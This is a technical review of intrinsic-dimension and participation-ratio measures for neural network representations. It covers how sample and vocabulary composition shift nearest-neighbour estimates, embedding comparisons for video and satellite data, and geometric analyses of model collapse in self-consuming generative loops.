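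Ansuini and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added a random amount of brightness to each MNIST digit, the same for every pixel in an image. This stretched the cloud greatly in one direction, and the estimated dimension at the input fell from about 13 to about 3, although the differences between the digits remained. A network trained on these images still reached about 98% accuracy. Its dimension curve rose before it fell, whereas the curve for the original digits had no initial rise. The rise probably occurred because the early layers removed most of the brightness variation, which carries no information about the label, so that the differences between digits again determined which images were neighbours.

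This would also explain the link between measured dimension and spectral entropy. When a layer shrinks a dominant direction or enlarges faint ones, the variance becomes more even and more directions contribute to the distances between neighbours. Spectral entropy and measured dimension then both rise, though the true dimension need not change.

The idea that dimension can be measured only at some scale predates the theorem. Ansuini and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues wrote that the dimension of real data depends on scale. A referee went further in the NeurIPS reviews of *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019), arguing that the real dimension of natural images is presumably infinite and that noise and sample size determine an effective one. The theorem rules out the stronger claim that the early layers of an image network create new independent directions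 of variation.

Estimator bias may also account for part of the rise. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, cite the theorem and distinguish an estimator's behaviour from the true dimension. In four image networks, they found the same rise and fall with TwoNN, the Levina–Bickel estimator and a modified form of DANCo, which is calibrated on reference data, but the height of the peak was much less certain. The modified DANCo gave 17 to 37 at the peaks when they required the average angle to match the reference data, and 115 to 248 when they allowed it to differ. In simulated data of dimension 70 whose points varied in their distance from the centre, a related pair of methods gave 23 and 67. Differences in vector length between inputs can therefore strongly distort such estimates.

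### Using a layer curve

A layer curve can still describe a network empirically. If the inputs, the number of points and k are the same, a difference in estimated dimension between a trained and an untrained network reflects a real difference in how their points are arranged. The comparison between ordinary and shuffled text is informative in the same way, except that k differs between the two. Neither comparison requires the estimates to equal the true dimension.

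The curve can also help researchers find layers worth examining. Cheng and colleagues' classifier results suggest that the peak is a reasonable place to look for representations that transfer to other tasks. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, found that a layer's estimated dimension corresponds strongly to how well its activations predict people's brain responses to language. Local estimates can also help compare whole models. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) associates lower values with stronger agreement between models' representations. Researchers can test each of these uses directly by checking its predictions.

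The curve does not reliably show how many coordinates a layer needs. A layer with an estimated dimension of 20 may need more than 20 coordinates to preserve all its information, because directions along which the data varies much less than the distance between neighbours hardly affect the estimate but may still carry information that later layers use.

Schulte and Rügamer recommend reporting an entropy-based measure alongside the local estimate. If both rise, the first explanation to consider is that variance has become more evenly distributed. If only the local estimate rises, the cause is more likely something the covariance matrix does not determine, such as curvature, clustering or noise at the scale of the nearest neighbours.

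## Changing the data while the model stays fixed

The choice of dataset can reverse a result even when the network is frozen, as in the comparison of nouns and prepositions in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*. Osman, Baroni and Macocco took 10,000 Wikipedia passages per word class, cut each one off at a noun or a preposition, ran them through the language model Qwen3-8B, and estimated the local dimension of the last word's vectors.

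Nouns had a higher dimension than prepositions when the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words and the preposition sample about 43. The order reversed when the researchers sampled 25 words from each class and 400 passages for each word.

### Eleven levels of lexical diversity

Osman and colleagues built eleven datasets of 10,000 passages each to isolate the effect of vocabulary. The number of different final nouns ranged from 1 to 10,000, and within a dataset every noun appeared equally often. Each passage had three complete sentences and a fourth that stopped at the noun. The contexts varied freely in every dataset, so even the one with a single noun contained 10,000 different passages. The researchers used GRIDE, which compares the distances to two neighbours, in this case the k-th and the (k/2)-th, for six values of k from 16 to 512.

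At every k, the datasets split into two groups. Those with few nouns had low estimates, and adding nouns lowered them further. Those with many nouns had high estimates, and adding nouns raised them until they levelled off. At each k, one dataset had low estimates in the early layers but joined the high group by the last layers. This intermediate dataset had fewer nouns when k was larger.

### Counting same-word neighbours

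If n nouns share N samples equally, each noun has m = N/n samples, and every sample has m − 1 others with the same noun. Suppose these are its m − 1 nearest neighbours. The k-th neighbour then has the same noun if k is less than m, and a different noun otherwise. The change begins at m = k, which means N/n = k, or

n = N/k

With 10,000 samples and k = 128, this gives about 78 nouns. GRIDE also uses the 64th neighbour, which leaves the cluster only when m has fallen to 64, at about 156 nouns. Three of the datasets show the steps:

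| Nouns | Samples per noun | 64th neighbour | 128th neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | Same noun | Same noun |
| 100 | 100 | Same noun | Different noun |
| 250 | 40 | Different noun | Different noun |

With 50 nouns, the estimate describes how one noun's vector varies between contexts, which Osman and colleagues call the local regime. With 250 nouns, it describes how the vectors of different nouns lie relative to one another, which they call the global regime. With 100 nouns, it mixes the two.

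The formula, which has no adjustable parameters, predicted the change at all six values of k. When the researchers plotted the estimates against k/m, the six curves nearly coincided and rose at the predicted point. The change also occurred where predicted in seven other models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, with the Levina–Bickel estimator, and with a mixture of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The position of the change therefore depends on the dataset and k, not on the network.

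With 100 nouns and k = 128, at least 29 of the 128 neighbours must have a different noun, wherever the points lie. A smaller neighbourhood may also contain more than one noun, so the researchers measured the share of each sample's m − 1 nearest neighbours that had the same noun. This share was close to 1 in the early and middle layers but fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the final layers for the most diverse datasets.

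That is still far above chance, about 1 in 5,000 for 5,000 nouns, and the change still came at the predicted point. However, in late layers an estimate may include many other words even when k is below m, so a researcher needs to check the same-word share as well as the formula.

The intermediate dataset also had a sharp second peak in the late layers. Osman and colleagues attribute it to the move from one regime to the other, so a late peak need not reflect a separate stage of processing. The peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes, so it is less likely to be an effect of vocabulary.

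### What the reversal means

Within the local regime, estimates fell as the number of samples per noun fell. Osman and colleagues conjecture that more contexts reveal more of the directions in which a noun's vector can vary. The agreement between the six curves suggests that the estimates depend more on the share of the cluster that the neighbourhood covers than on the number of contexts. For example, a neighbourhood of 32 in a cluster of 100 covers the same share as a neighbourhood of 128 in a cluster of 400, and the estimates are nearly the same, although the second noun has four times as many contexts. As that share grows, the neighbourhood reaches the edge of the cluster, where nearest-neighbour estimates are too low.

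The regimes also explain the reversal between nouns and prepositions. In the unmatched comparison, each noun had about four samples and k was 128, so the estimate for nouns was global. Prepositions had more than 200 samples each on average, so the estimate for the common ones was probably local. The comparison was between the arrangement of thousands of nouns and the contexts of a few prepositions.

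With 400 samples per word, both estimates were local, so the result means that a typical preposition in the sample varies in more directions between contexts than a typical noun. This is plausible, since *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that the vectors of function words such as prepositions differ greatly between contexts. The result does not mean that prepositions as a class occupy more dimensions than nouns as a class. A global comparison of the classes with the same samples would need k to be at least 800, and the estimate would then describe the arrangement of only 25 words.

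*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) had already reported that the more distinct words a class contained, the less its radius and dimension grew between the input and output layers. That was a correlation across existing word classes, whereas Osman and colleagues varied the vocabulary and kept the word class fixed.

### Duplicates and clusters in other data

The same counting applies to any dataset with clusters, such as frames from the same video or paraphrases of the same question. Even with a fixed vocabulary, collecting more data can change whether the estimate is local or global. With 100 nouns and k = 128, the estimate is global for 5,000 samples, mixed for 10,000 and local for 20,000. Facco and colleagues warned that the density of the sample sets the scale of a nearest-neighbour estimate, which may not be the scale of interest. Equal sample sizes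 do not solve the problem, because two datasets of 10,000 points can have clusters of very different sizes.

If someone adds five close paraphrases of every question to a dataset, the local dimension estimate with k = 4 may then measure only how paraphrases differ, instead of how questions differ. The estimate could rise or fall even though the range of topics is unchanged.

The participation ratio, by contrast, stays the same when every point is copied equally often, because the mean and covariance don't change, but uneven copying changes it. For example, if a cloud has a variance of 1 in each of 50 directions and one typical point is copied until it makes up a tenth of the data, the ratio falls from 50 to about 36, because the distance between that point and the others adds variance in a single direction. Whether this is an error depends on where the copies came from. The lower ratio reflects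 a real loss of variety if a generative model keeps producing the same image, but it reflects how the data was collected if a web crawler saved the same image many times.

Exact copies are easy to find because their nearest neighbour is at distance zero. In particle physics, *Probing the Geometry of Viable Froggatt-Nielsen-like Flavor Textures* (2026) counts exact copies separately from ties, where a point's two nearest neighbours are equally far away. The data contained no exact copies, but under one distance measure, ties affected most of the sample, and the researchers judged the resulting estimate unreliable. Near-copies are harder to detect. If the points have labels such as word, speaker or video, the share of neighbours with the same label is a direct check.

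### Sentences that differ in one property

A better design changes one property and keeps the vocabulary the same. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 50,000 pairs of four-clause sentences that differed only in whether "and" or "that" joined the clauses. For example, "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" lists two events. Replacing "and" with "that" makes the second clause part of the first. They applied TwoNN to the last token's representations in six models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters.

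The two kinds of sentence had similar dimensions in the early layers, but from around the middle layers onwards the "that" sentences had higher dimensions in every model. Vocabulary can hardly explain this, because both versions of a sentence ended with the same verb, from a list of 65. With 10,000 sentences per estimate, each verb had about 150 samples, so the two neighbours TwoNN uses could easily share a verb in both conditions.

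Replacing "and" with "or" also raised the estimate in five of the six models, although "or" adds no nesting, so nesting is not the only property that raises it. For two-clause sentences, the difference between "and" and "that" was small or absent. Longer sentences generally had higher dimensions, so the values are comparable only between sentences of similar length.

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, varied the number of independent choices in a sentence. Each sentence had 17 words, 12 of them drawn from separate lists of 50. In one dataset, they chose all 12 independently. In the others, they tied neighbouring words together in groups of two, three or four, which left six, four or three independent choices but kept each word's frequency the same.

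With fewer independent choices per sentence, TwoNN estimates were lower and fewer principal components were needed to explain 99% of the variance, across model sizes and families. But tying words together to reduce the number of choices also creates near-copies. If each group of four words has 50 versions, a sentence in a dataset of 10,000 has about twelve others that differ from it in only one group. With 12 independent words, it has practically none that differ in only one word. The design therefore cannot separate the effect of fewer choices from the effect of more near-repetition.

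Shuffling the words within each sentence lowered the TwoNN estimate but raised the number of principal components. This is evidence against using local dimension as a stand-in for the spread of variance, although Schulte and Rügamer's layer curves might seem to support that use. The results conflict only partly, because counting components up to a 99% threshold includes low-variance directions that have little effect on spectral entropy. The choice of final words may also be a confound. Unless every sequence ended with a full stop, the last token came from a list of 50 occupations in the ordinary sentences but could be any word in the shuffled ones. According to Osman and colleagues' results, spreading the same number of samples over more final words can lower a local estimate. The wider choice of words could also add principal components.

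Vallisa and colleagues compared word classes by searching for each word's neighbours among all the words of the same document and only then averaging over each class. The size of a class therefore does not limit how many neighbours its members can have. In two encoders, which read text in both directions, and two decoders, which read it from left to right, the dimension of function words generally peaked and fell earlier than that of content words. Vocabulary can still affect these results, because a document of 1,200 words may contain dozens of copies of "the" but only a few of most nouns.

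### Comparing video collections

*Open-AoE* (2026), a paper by researchers at Ant Group and several universities, presents about 2,000 hours of first-person smartphone video of people handling objects. The researchers used the participation ratio to compare this dataset with three similar ones, OpenEgo, EgoDex and EgoXtreme. They converted each frame to a vector with CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, and scaled the vector to length 1. In each of 3,000 draws, they sampled 2,000 frames from every dataset without replacement. Open-AoE had an average participation ratio of 40.5 and an average effective rank of 97.4, and it ranked first on both measures in every draw.

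The design keeps the extractor and the number of frames the same. If the 2,000 frames were independent, the sampling bias would be small, and correcting for it with Chun and colleagues' law would raise the ratio only from 40.5 to about 41.3. But frames from one video resemble one another. If the 2,000 frames carried as much information as 200 independent ones, the corrected ratio would be about 51. The bias may therefore differ between collections, depending on how many separate videos the frames come from.

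The 3,000 draws all come from the same pool of videos, about 100 hours from each of the three larger collections and all of EgoXtreme. They show that the choice of frames hardly affects the ranking, but not that another 100 hours of video would produce the same ranking. Drawing whole videos or contributors instead of single frames would test that better.

The ratio also does not identify what varies. A random 100 hours of Open-AoE included more than 400 phone models, while EgoDex used one type of device. Different lenses, exposure and rooms can add directions of variance even if people perform the same actions. The higher ratio is good evidence that the images are more varied, but much weaker evidence that people handle objects in more varied ways. One could separate the two by filming the same tasks with one phone and then with many.

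### Mapping the United States

AlphaEarth, a model from Google, summarises a year of satellite observations of each ten-metre square of land as a vector of 64 numbers. Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026), in *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, collected 12.1 million of these vectors for 2017 to 2023 from a regular grid over the contiguous United States, with points about 2.75 kilometres apart. A million of the vectors, drawn equally from the seven years, had a participation ratio of 13.3. The Levina–Bickel estimate, averaged over 200,000 points, was 10.4 with 20 neighbours and 9.3 with 100.

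The researchers take the gap between 10.4 and 13.3 as a sign that the cloud is curved. This would follow if both numbers were exact and the cloud were a single manifold, because a flat manifold's participation ratio cannot exceed its dimension. But several separate flat pieces can produce the same gap, and nearest-neighbour estimates are often too low at these dimensions.

The participation ratio, computed separately for each year, averaged 12.9 with a standard deviation of 0.12, and the local estimates were also stable. The model, region and grid were the same every year, so little besides the land, weather and satellite data could differ. The pooled ratio may be slightly higher because shifts between years add some variance in new directions.

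Rotating the cloud of vectors would leave the ratio unchanged, so a stable ratio does not show that the vectors stayed in place. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on whether they did. Classifiers trained to recognise cultivated land from one year's AlphaEarth vectors for Maine remained accurate on other years between 2018 and 2023, whereas a large rotation between years would have made them fail.

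Local dimension varied more with geography than with the year. On Rahman and colleagues' map, it was highest along mountain fronts and in transitions between ecosystems, and lowest on the Great Plains. This fits the idea that uniform landscapes vary in fewer ways, but the scale probably differs too. Where many places look alike, the 20 nearest neighbours are likely to be closer together than in the mountains, so the same k measures variation over a shorter distance. The researchers also tested whether a point's ten nearest neighbours had similar environments. The environments tended to be less similar where local dimension was higher (a rank correlation of 0.27), but the average distance to the neighbours predicted this dissimilarity better (0.48).

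The choice of region also affects the participation ratio. In Mughees and colleagues' Maine data, three principal components account for about 57% of the variance, which limits the ratio to about 9, well below the national 13.3. They deliberately favoured farmland when sampling, so the limit does not apply to Maine as a whole.

All AlphaEarth vectors have length 1, so the concentration values that Mughees and colleagues report for the Maine data imply a class spread of about 0.61 for cultivated land and 0.57 for other land. They suggest, but did not test, that cultivated land varies more because it includes potatoes, hay, blueberries and other crops, while forest dominates the other land. If so, dividing the cultivated class by crop would reduce its spread without changing any vectors.

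## Generative models fed their own output

AI-generated text and images now end up in later models' training data, and researchers use the term model collapse for the deterioration that can follow. In the simplest experiments, such as the one by Shumailov and colleagues with a variational autoencoder, each generation trains only on the previous generation's output. Vats and colleagues used all three measures to track several such feedback loops for up to 250 generations.

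Researchers do not agree on a definition of collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some concern the model's error on real data, which may rise slightly, rise sharply or grow without limit. Others concern the shape of the distribution, where variance may shrink towards zero, rare cases may vanish or separate groups may merge. Geometric measures are mainly relevant to these changes in shape.

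The simplest case is a normal distribution refitted repeatedly to samples from the previous fit. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) assume that the mean is known and re-estimate only the variance, using n samples per generation. Each estimate is correct on average, but the errors multiply. After many generations, the variance is almost certainly close to zero. Yet its expected squared error after T generations is σ⁴[(1 + 2/n)^T − 1], where σ² is the original variance, and this grows without limit because rare runs with enormous variances dominate the average.

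In a typical run, the variance shrinks by a factor of about e^(−1/n) per generation. With 100 samples per generation, it falls by about 63% over 100 generations. Vats and colleagues' retrained MNIST loops used 50,000 images per generation, which would reduce the fall to 0.2%. By Chun and colleagues' sampling law, each refit at that size adds about 1/50,000 to the inverse of the participation ratio, so 100 generations would lower a ratio of 10 only to about 9.8. Diffusion models are not normal distributions, but the calculation suggests that any large changes in these loops come mainly from model errors rather than random sampling.

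The retrained loops also discard all real data after the first generation. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), loss of variance is in theory inevitable in this case, whereas adding synthetic data to the existing data can keep a loop stable. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) derives the minimum ratio of human to synthetic data needed to keep a loop within a stable region. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) studies loops that receive new real data in every generation. With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the best weight for the real data is about 0.62, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Schaeffer and colleagues consider it unrealistic that large commercial models would be trained with all real data replaced, so the experiments below are closer to stress tests than to forecasts.

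### Retrained and frozen loops

Vats and colleagues worked mostly with diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. In the retrained loops, they trained a new model from scratch in every generation. One version received a class label for each image it had to produce, and the other received no guidance. Both ran for 100 generations on MNIST. The version with labels also ran for ten generations on ImageNet-5, a collection of photographs grouped as cats, terriers, insects, monkeys and wading birds.

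In the frozen loops, the generative model stayed fixed. It had learned to generate an image from the activations that a classifier produced for another image. Each generated image went back through the classifier, and the resulting activations guided the next image. The loop ran for 250 generations starting from the 10,000 MNIST test images and for 50 generations starting from 10,000 ImageNet-5 photographs.

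Two further loops involved no randomness. In the first, the researchers applied CycleGAN, a pair of networks that turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras and back, for 200 generations. In the second, they added a room's echo to a recording of *War and Peace* 50 times, for each of ten rooms. The echo loop is based on Alvin Lucier's 1969 piece *I Am Sitting in a Room*, in which he played back and re-recorded his own speech until only the tones the room reinforced were left.

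The sample size reported for the retrained ImageNet-5 loop is inconsistent. The paper gives 50,000 images per generation, with 5,000 per class, but five classes of 5,000 make 25,000. The figures would fit the ten classes of MNIST, so one of them may be a copying error. If the true total was 25,000, the sample was half the size of the original dataset, which would hardly affect the spread or the participation ratio but could shift the local dimension. Vats and colleagues also do not report the number of neighbours k, so the scale at which they measured local dimension is unclear.

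### Local and cumulative drift

To find out whether a loop had settled, they used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). For two sets of images whose representations have means μ_a and μ_b and covariance matrices Σ_a and Σ_b, it is

FID = ‖μ_a − μ_b‖² + tr(Σ_a + Σ_b − 2(Σ_aΣ_b)^(1/2))

The first term is the squared distance between the means. The second term compares the covariances and, in one dimension, equals the squared difference between the standard deviations.

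Local drift is the FID between consecutive generations, and cumulative drift is the FID between the original images and the current generation. If both level off, Vats and colleagues conclude that the loop has reached "empirical stationarity".

| Loop | Local drift | Cumulative drift | Joint plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, retrained with labels | Falls sharply for about 40 generations, then slowly | Rises, then levels off | From about generation 90 of 100 |
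| MNIST, retrained without labels | Falls sharply for 30 generations, then slowly, with spikes | Rises almost in a straight line | None in 100 generations |
| MNIST, frozen | Falls for 20 generations, then stays small | Rises until about generation 200 | Last part of 250 generations |
| ImageNet-5, retrained with labels | Changes sharply, then hardly at all | Changes sharply, then hardly at all | Last three of 10 generations |
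| ImageNet-5, frozen | Changes rapidly, then levels off | Changes rapidly, then levels off | Most of 50 generations |

One of the plateaus is therefore based on about ten generations, and another on about three. The heights of the curves cannot be compared between datasets because MNIST and ImageNet-5 have different feature extractors.

The same small local drift can lead to very different cumulative drift. Suppose the mean moves by 0.1 in every generation while the covariance stays the same, so that local drift is always 0.01. If all the steps point in the same direction, the mean has moved by 10 after 100 generations, and cumulative drift is 10², or 100. If each step is perpendicular to all earlier ones, cumulative drift is 1. Both measures can also level off while the cloud is still moving, for example if it circles the original at a constant distance in equal steps.

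Cumulative drift does not show whether a distribution has shifted or lost variety. Schaeffer and colleagues make this point about a loop that re-estimates both the mean and the covariance of a normal distribution. The expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit because the mean keeps drifting, even though the variance shrinks to zero in almost every run. Plotting the mean and covariance terms of the FID separately would show which of them caused its almost linear rise in the MNIST loop without labels.

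### Eight patterns

Each of the three measures can rise or fall, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Vats and colleagues gave each a name:

| Pattern | Spread | Local dimension | Participation ratio | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent expansion | ↑ | ↑ | ↑ | A flat disc swells into a larger ball |
| Wrinkled expansion | ↑ | ↑ | ↓ | A sheet stretches lengthwise and crumples into fine folds |
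| Anisotropic expansion | ↑ | ↓ | ↑ | Round lumps stretch into strands that point in different directions |
| Oblate expansion | ↑ | ↓ | ↓ | Round lumps stretch into strands that all point the same way |
| Coherent contraction | ↓ | ↓ | ↓ | A ball shrinks into a smaller, flat disc |
| Anisotropic contraction | ↓ | ↓ | ↑ | A long, crumpled sheet shrinks, smooths out and becomes more nearly square |
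| Wrinkled contraction | ↓ | ↑ | ↓ | Strands that point in different directions shrink into small round lumps |
| Oblate contraction | ↓ | ↑ | ↑ | Parallel strands shrink into small round lumps |

The names can mislead because reversing a pattern flips all three signs, so the reverse of wrinkled expansion is anisotropic contraction, not wrinkled contraction. Uniform inflation raises only the spread, so Vats and colleagues' comparison of coherent expansion to an inflating balloon can also mislead.

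Five of the eight patterns occurred:

| Loop | Spread | Local dimension | Participation ratio | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, frozen | Rises, then levels off | Falls, then levels off | Falls, then levels off | Oblate expansion |
| ImageNet-5, frozen | Rises, then levels off | Rises, then levels off | Falls fast, then levels off | Wrinkled expansion |
| MNIST, retrained with labels | Falls, then levels off | Falls, then slowly rises | Falls | Coherent, then wrinkled contraction |
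| MNIST, retrained without labels | Falls steadily | Falls sharply, then rises slightly | Falls steadily | Coherent, then wrinkled contraction |
| ImageNet-5, retrained with labels | Falls | Falls | Falls | Coherent contraction |
| CycleGAN | Rises unevenly | Rises unevenly | Rises unevenly | Coherent expansion |
| Room echo | Rises, then falls | Rises, falls, rises | Falls | Wrinkled expansion, oblate expansion, wrinkled contraction |

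The three missing patterns all require the participation ratio to rise. It fell in every diffusion loop, which means that variance became concentrated in fewer directions. The spread and the local dimension rose or fell in all four possible combinations.

The images also deteriorated in different ways. The retrained MNIST models produced increasingly repetitive digits. These mostly remained recognisable, but in the loop without labels the digit 4 disappeared around generation 87. The retrained ImageNet-5 models lost most recognisable objects within five generations. Images from the frozen ImageNet-5 model still showed rough signs of each class, but the objects in them were tangled together.

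Vats and colleagues attribute the contrast between the datasets to compressibility, since a digit needs fewer dimensions than a photograph. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in training. Counting repeats, each MNIST model processed about 51 million images (200,000 batches of 256), while each ImageNet-5 model processed 12 million (300,000 batches of 40). The photographs were harder to learn and the models saw fewer of them, so each generation probably added larger errors. A better test of compressibility would run the same loop on two digits and on all ten, with the same number of images and the same training.

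### Neural resonance

Vats and colleagues call the outcome they see in the diffusion loops "neural resonance", by analogy with Lucier's piece. If a room preserves one frequency completely and weakens another by a tenth at every playback, the second has about 0.5% of its original strength after 50 playbacks. They argue that each generation similarly weakens most directions in latent space slightly and preserves a few, until the representations occupy a low-dimensional subspace that further generations leave unchanged.

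They give two necessary conditions for neural resonance. Directional contraction means that variance shrinks in most directions from one generation to the next. Ergodicity means that the loop eventually approaches the same stationary distribution wherever it starts, and another generation would not change that distribution. By their account, CycleGAN meets neither condition. The room echo, the modern version of the piece that inspired the idea, contracts but is not ergodic, so it does not count as neural resonance.

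Their proof of ergodicity treats a frozen loop as a Markov chain, in which the next image depends only on the current one:

1. The sampler adds Gaussian noise, so from any image there is a positive probability of landing in any region of the space of possible images.
2. The chain can therefore reach every region, and it cannot be locked into a fixed cycle.
3. Pixel values are bounded. If the probability density of a step is continuous, it has a smallest value ε above zero.
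4. Every step then includes at least a small chance of a fresh start that does not depend on the current image. Over time, these fresh starts erase the influence of the first image.

By the same reasoning, the remaining influence of the first image after n generations is at most (1 − ε)^n. But ε corresponds to the least likely transition, such as from a clean 3 to a particular pattern of static, and for images of 784 pixels it is so small that (1 − ε)^250 is practically 1. The theorem therefore guarantees eventual convergence but does not explain a plateau after 20 or 200 generations. Positive probability everywhere also means that the images cannot lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface, though nearly all their variance can lie along a few directions.

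Retraining makes the argument harder because the model changes along with the images. Vats and colleagues include the model's parameters in the state of the chain and say that the proof extends to this case. The refitted normal distribution gives reason to doubt this. Its samples can take any value in every generation, yet its variance shrinks towards zero. If the mean is re-estimated too, its steps shrink with the variance, so it settles at a point that depends on the starting data and on chance. Bounding the values would not solve the problem, since ε would also shrink with the variance. A proof for retrained models would have to show that a loop can recover lost variety, such as the missing 4s.

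Starting the same loop from very different inputs is one way to test for forgetting. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) reports such a test with two frozen models, one that drew a picture from a text and one that described the picture in at most 50 words. The researchers used 100 deliberately varied prompts at each of seven levels of randomness. After 100 rounds, they could sort the results of all 700 runs into 12 motifs, such as lighthouses in storms and Gothic cathedrals.

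The change per round steadied after about 20 rounds, and the distance from the starting text also levelled off, so these loops had reached a joint plateau. But Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic* reports that in runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the images sometimes switched suddenly to another motif several hundred rounds later. This is compatible with ergodicity, because single images can keep changing while the proportions of the motifs stay the same. However, the late switches suggest that 100 rounds are too few to measure those proportions. Hintze and colleagues did not analyse the longer runs systematically.

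The evidence for contraction in Vats and colleagues' loops is partly circular, because the falling participation ratio is used as evidence for both the condition and the result. The ratio can also fall when one direction gains variance and no direction loses any. The eigenvalues would distinguish this case from contraction. The subspace could also still be rotating when the ratio is constant. A more direct test would measure how much of the variance in generation 100 lies along the main directions of generation 90.

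Vats and colleagues say that the MNIST loop without labels meets both of the theory's conditions, but neither its cumulative drift nor its participation ratio had levelled off after 100 generations. They expect it to settle eventually but don't predict when, so the run isn't evidence for or against the theory.

### What the signs leave out

The eight patterns cover every combination of rises and falls, so any change fits one of them, even a change caused by chance. If the three estimates only fluctuated randomly and independently, each pattern would appear about one time in eight. The fact that a change fits a pattern is therefore no evidence that the pattern describes a real process.

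The signs also omit the size of a change, so a spread that rises from 10 to 10.1 gets the same arrow as one that rises from 10 to 20. With 50,000 images, sampling noise is unlikely to cause the steep falls on MNIST. The slight late rise in local dimension in the loop without labels is less certain, because Vats and colleagues describe a single run of each loop. Several runs with different random seeds would show how large a rise can occur by chance. Dividing a curve into early, middle and late phases also gives the analyst more freedom to affect the signs, especially if they choose the boundaries after seeing the curve.

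Even a reliable sign can have several geometric causes. In the frozen MNIST loop, the spread rose while both dimensions fell, which Vats and colleagues interpret as clusters stretching along a few directions. Alternatively, images may have drifted from one digit to another but kept the label of the image they descended from. Vats and colleagues do not specify how they labelled images in this loop. In the example of the eight digits, completely mixing the labels would raise the spread from 2.0 to 3.5 without moving any points.

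In the loop without labels, a classifier assigned every image to a digit, which avoids outdated labels. But when the 4s disappear, their class has no spread to measure, so the average covers nine classes instead of ten and can jump even if the other digits stay the same.

The late rise in local dimension in the retrained MNIST loops could also come from something other than wrinkles, such as small random flaws in the images. Suppose the meaningful variation within a class has a total variance of 5, and the flaws add a total of 0.2 spread over many other directions. The flaws then make up about 4% of the variance within the class. If the meaningful variance shrinks to 0.05 and the flaws remain, they make up 80%. The class spread falls, but the local dimension estimate rises because neighbours now differ mostly by noise. The pooled participation ratio can stay low if differences between the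 class centres dominate the total variance.

In a more extreme case, the room echo, Vats and colleagues report that the local dimension reached very large values while the participation ratio fell nearly to zero. The participation ratio of any cloud with some variance is at least 1, so their plot must use a different scale or formula. The high local estimates could mean that the recordings had become almost identical apart from small random differences, which would make the distances between neighbours nearly equal.

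The measurements are also limited because they all depend on feature extractors trained on real data. By the tenth generation, the retrained ImageNet-5 models produced something close to random noise with faint silhouettes. In pixel space, random noise varies in far more directions than photographs do. The fall in both dimensions may therefore mean that Inception-V3 gives similar representations to different images of unfamiliar noise. For CycleGAN, Vats and colleagues could not estimate drift reliably because the images had become too different from the classifier's training data. The same problem could affect the three geometric measures for CycleGAN, which also come from Inception-V3. Repeating the measurements with another extractor and with raw pixels would help separate changes in the images from the extractor's response to them.

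### Other geometric studies of collapse

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a different extractor and report results that seem at first to contradict the picture of contraction. In *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*, they fine-tuned diffusion models on their own images for six generations, using MNIST and the celebrity faces of CelebA. They measured every generation with the first model's encoder, which had seen only real images. To compute their score, they sum the singular values of each class's representation matrix, add these sums across classes, and subtract the sum of the singular values for all classes together. The score is zero if the classes occupy perpendicular subspaces. It rose from generation to generation, which they interpret as classes losing their low-dimensional structure and becoming entangled.

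However, this score can rise while global dimension falls. For example, two classes might each contain 100 vectors of length 1 along a single direction. If the two directions are perpendicular, the singular values add up to 10 for each class and 20 for both together, so the score is 0. If both classes lie along the same direction, the joint sum is 14.1 and the score is 5.9, although the vectors now span one direction instead of two. Doubling all activations also doubles the score. Cai and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that the representations changed, but it does not establish that each class spread into more directions.

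For language models, *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues computed from the embeddings of a model's outputs. It subtracts a term for the number of embeddings so that a larger sample does not look more varied. This measure responds strongly to changes in directions with little variance, which barely affect the participation ratio. If the eigenvalues are 4, 2, 1 and 0.01 and the last falls to 0.0001, the sum of logarithms falls by 4.6, while the participation ratio stays at about 2.3. The measure could therefore detect the loss of rare kinds of variation earlier, but it is also more sensitive to noise in those directions.

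Covariance-based measures can miss collapse if the points gather into many small clusters. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) retrained diffusion models from scratch on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The generated images formed many compact clusters, but the overall region they covered stayed fairly stable. Later models increasingly copied their training images.

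Suppose a cloud has variance 1 in each of 50 directions, and its points then gather around 1,000 centres drawn from the same distribution. The total variance hardly changes and the participation ratio falls only from 50 to about 48, although the dataset now contains little more than 1,000 distinct images. The local dimension may rise or fall, depending on whether k neighbours fit inside one cluster. In *PLDiv*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) propose a measure that would detect this change. It connects all the points with the shortest possible network, adds up the squared lengths of the links and divides the sum by four. Near-copies contribute almost nothing because their links are short.

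Shi and colleagues tracked the clustering with an entropy estimate based on the distance from each training image to its nearest neighbour. They compared it with the average distance from a generated image to the nearest training image, which is small when a model copies training images. The entropy correlated with the logarithm of that distance at 0.91, while total variance correlated with it much more weakly. Part of the strong correlation may arise simply because both quantities depend on nearest-neighbour distances.

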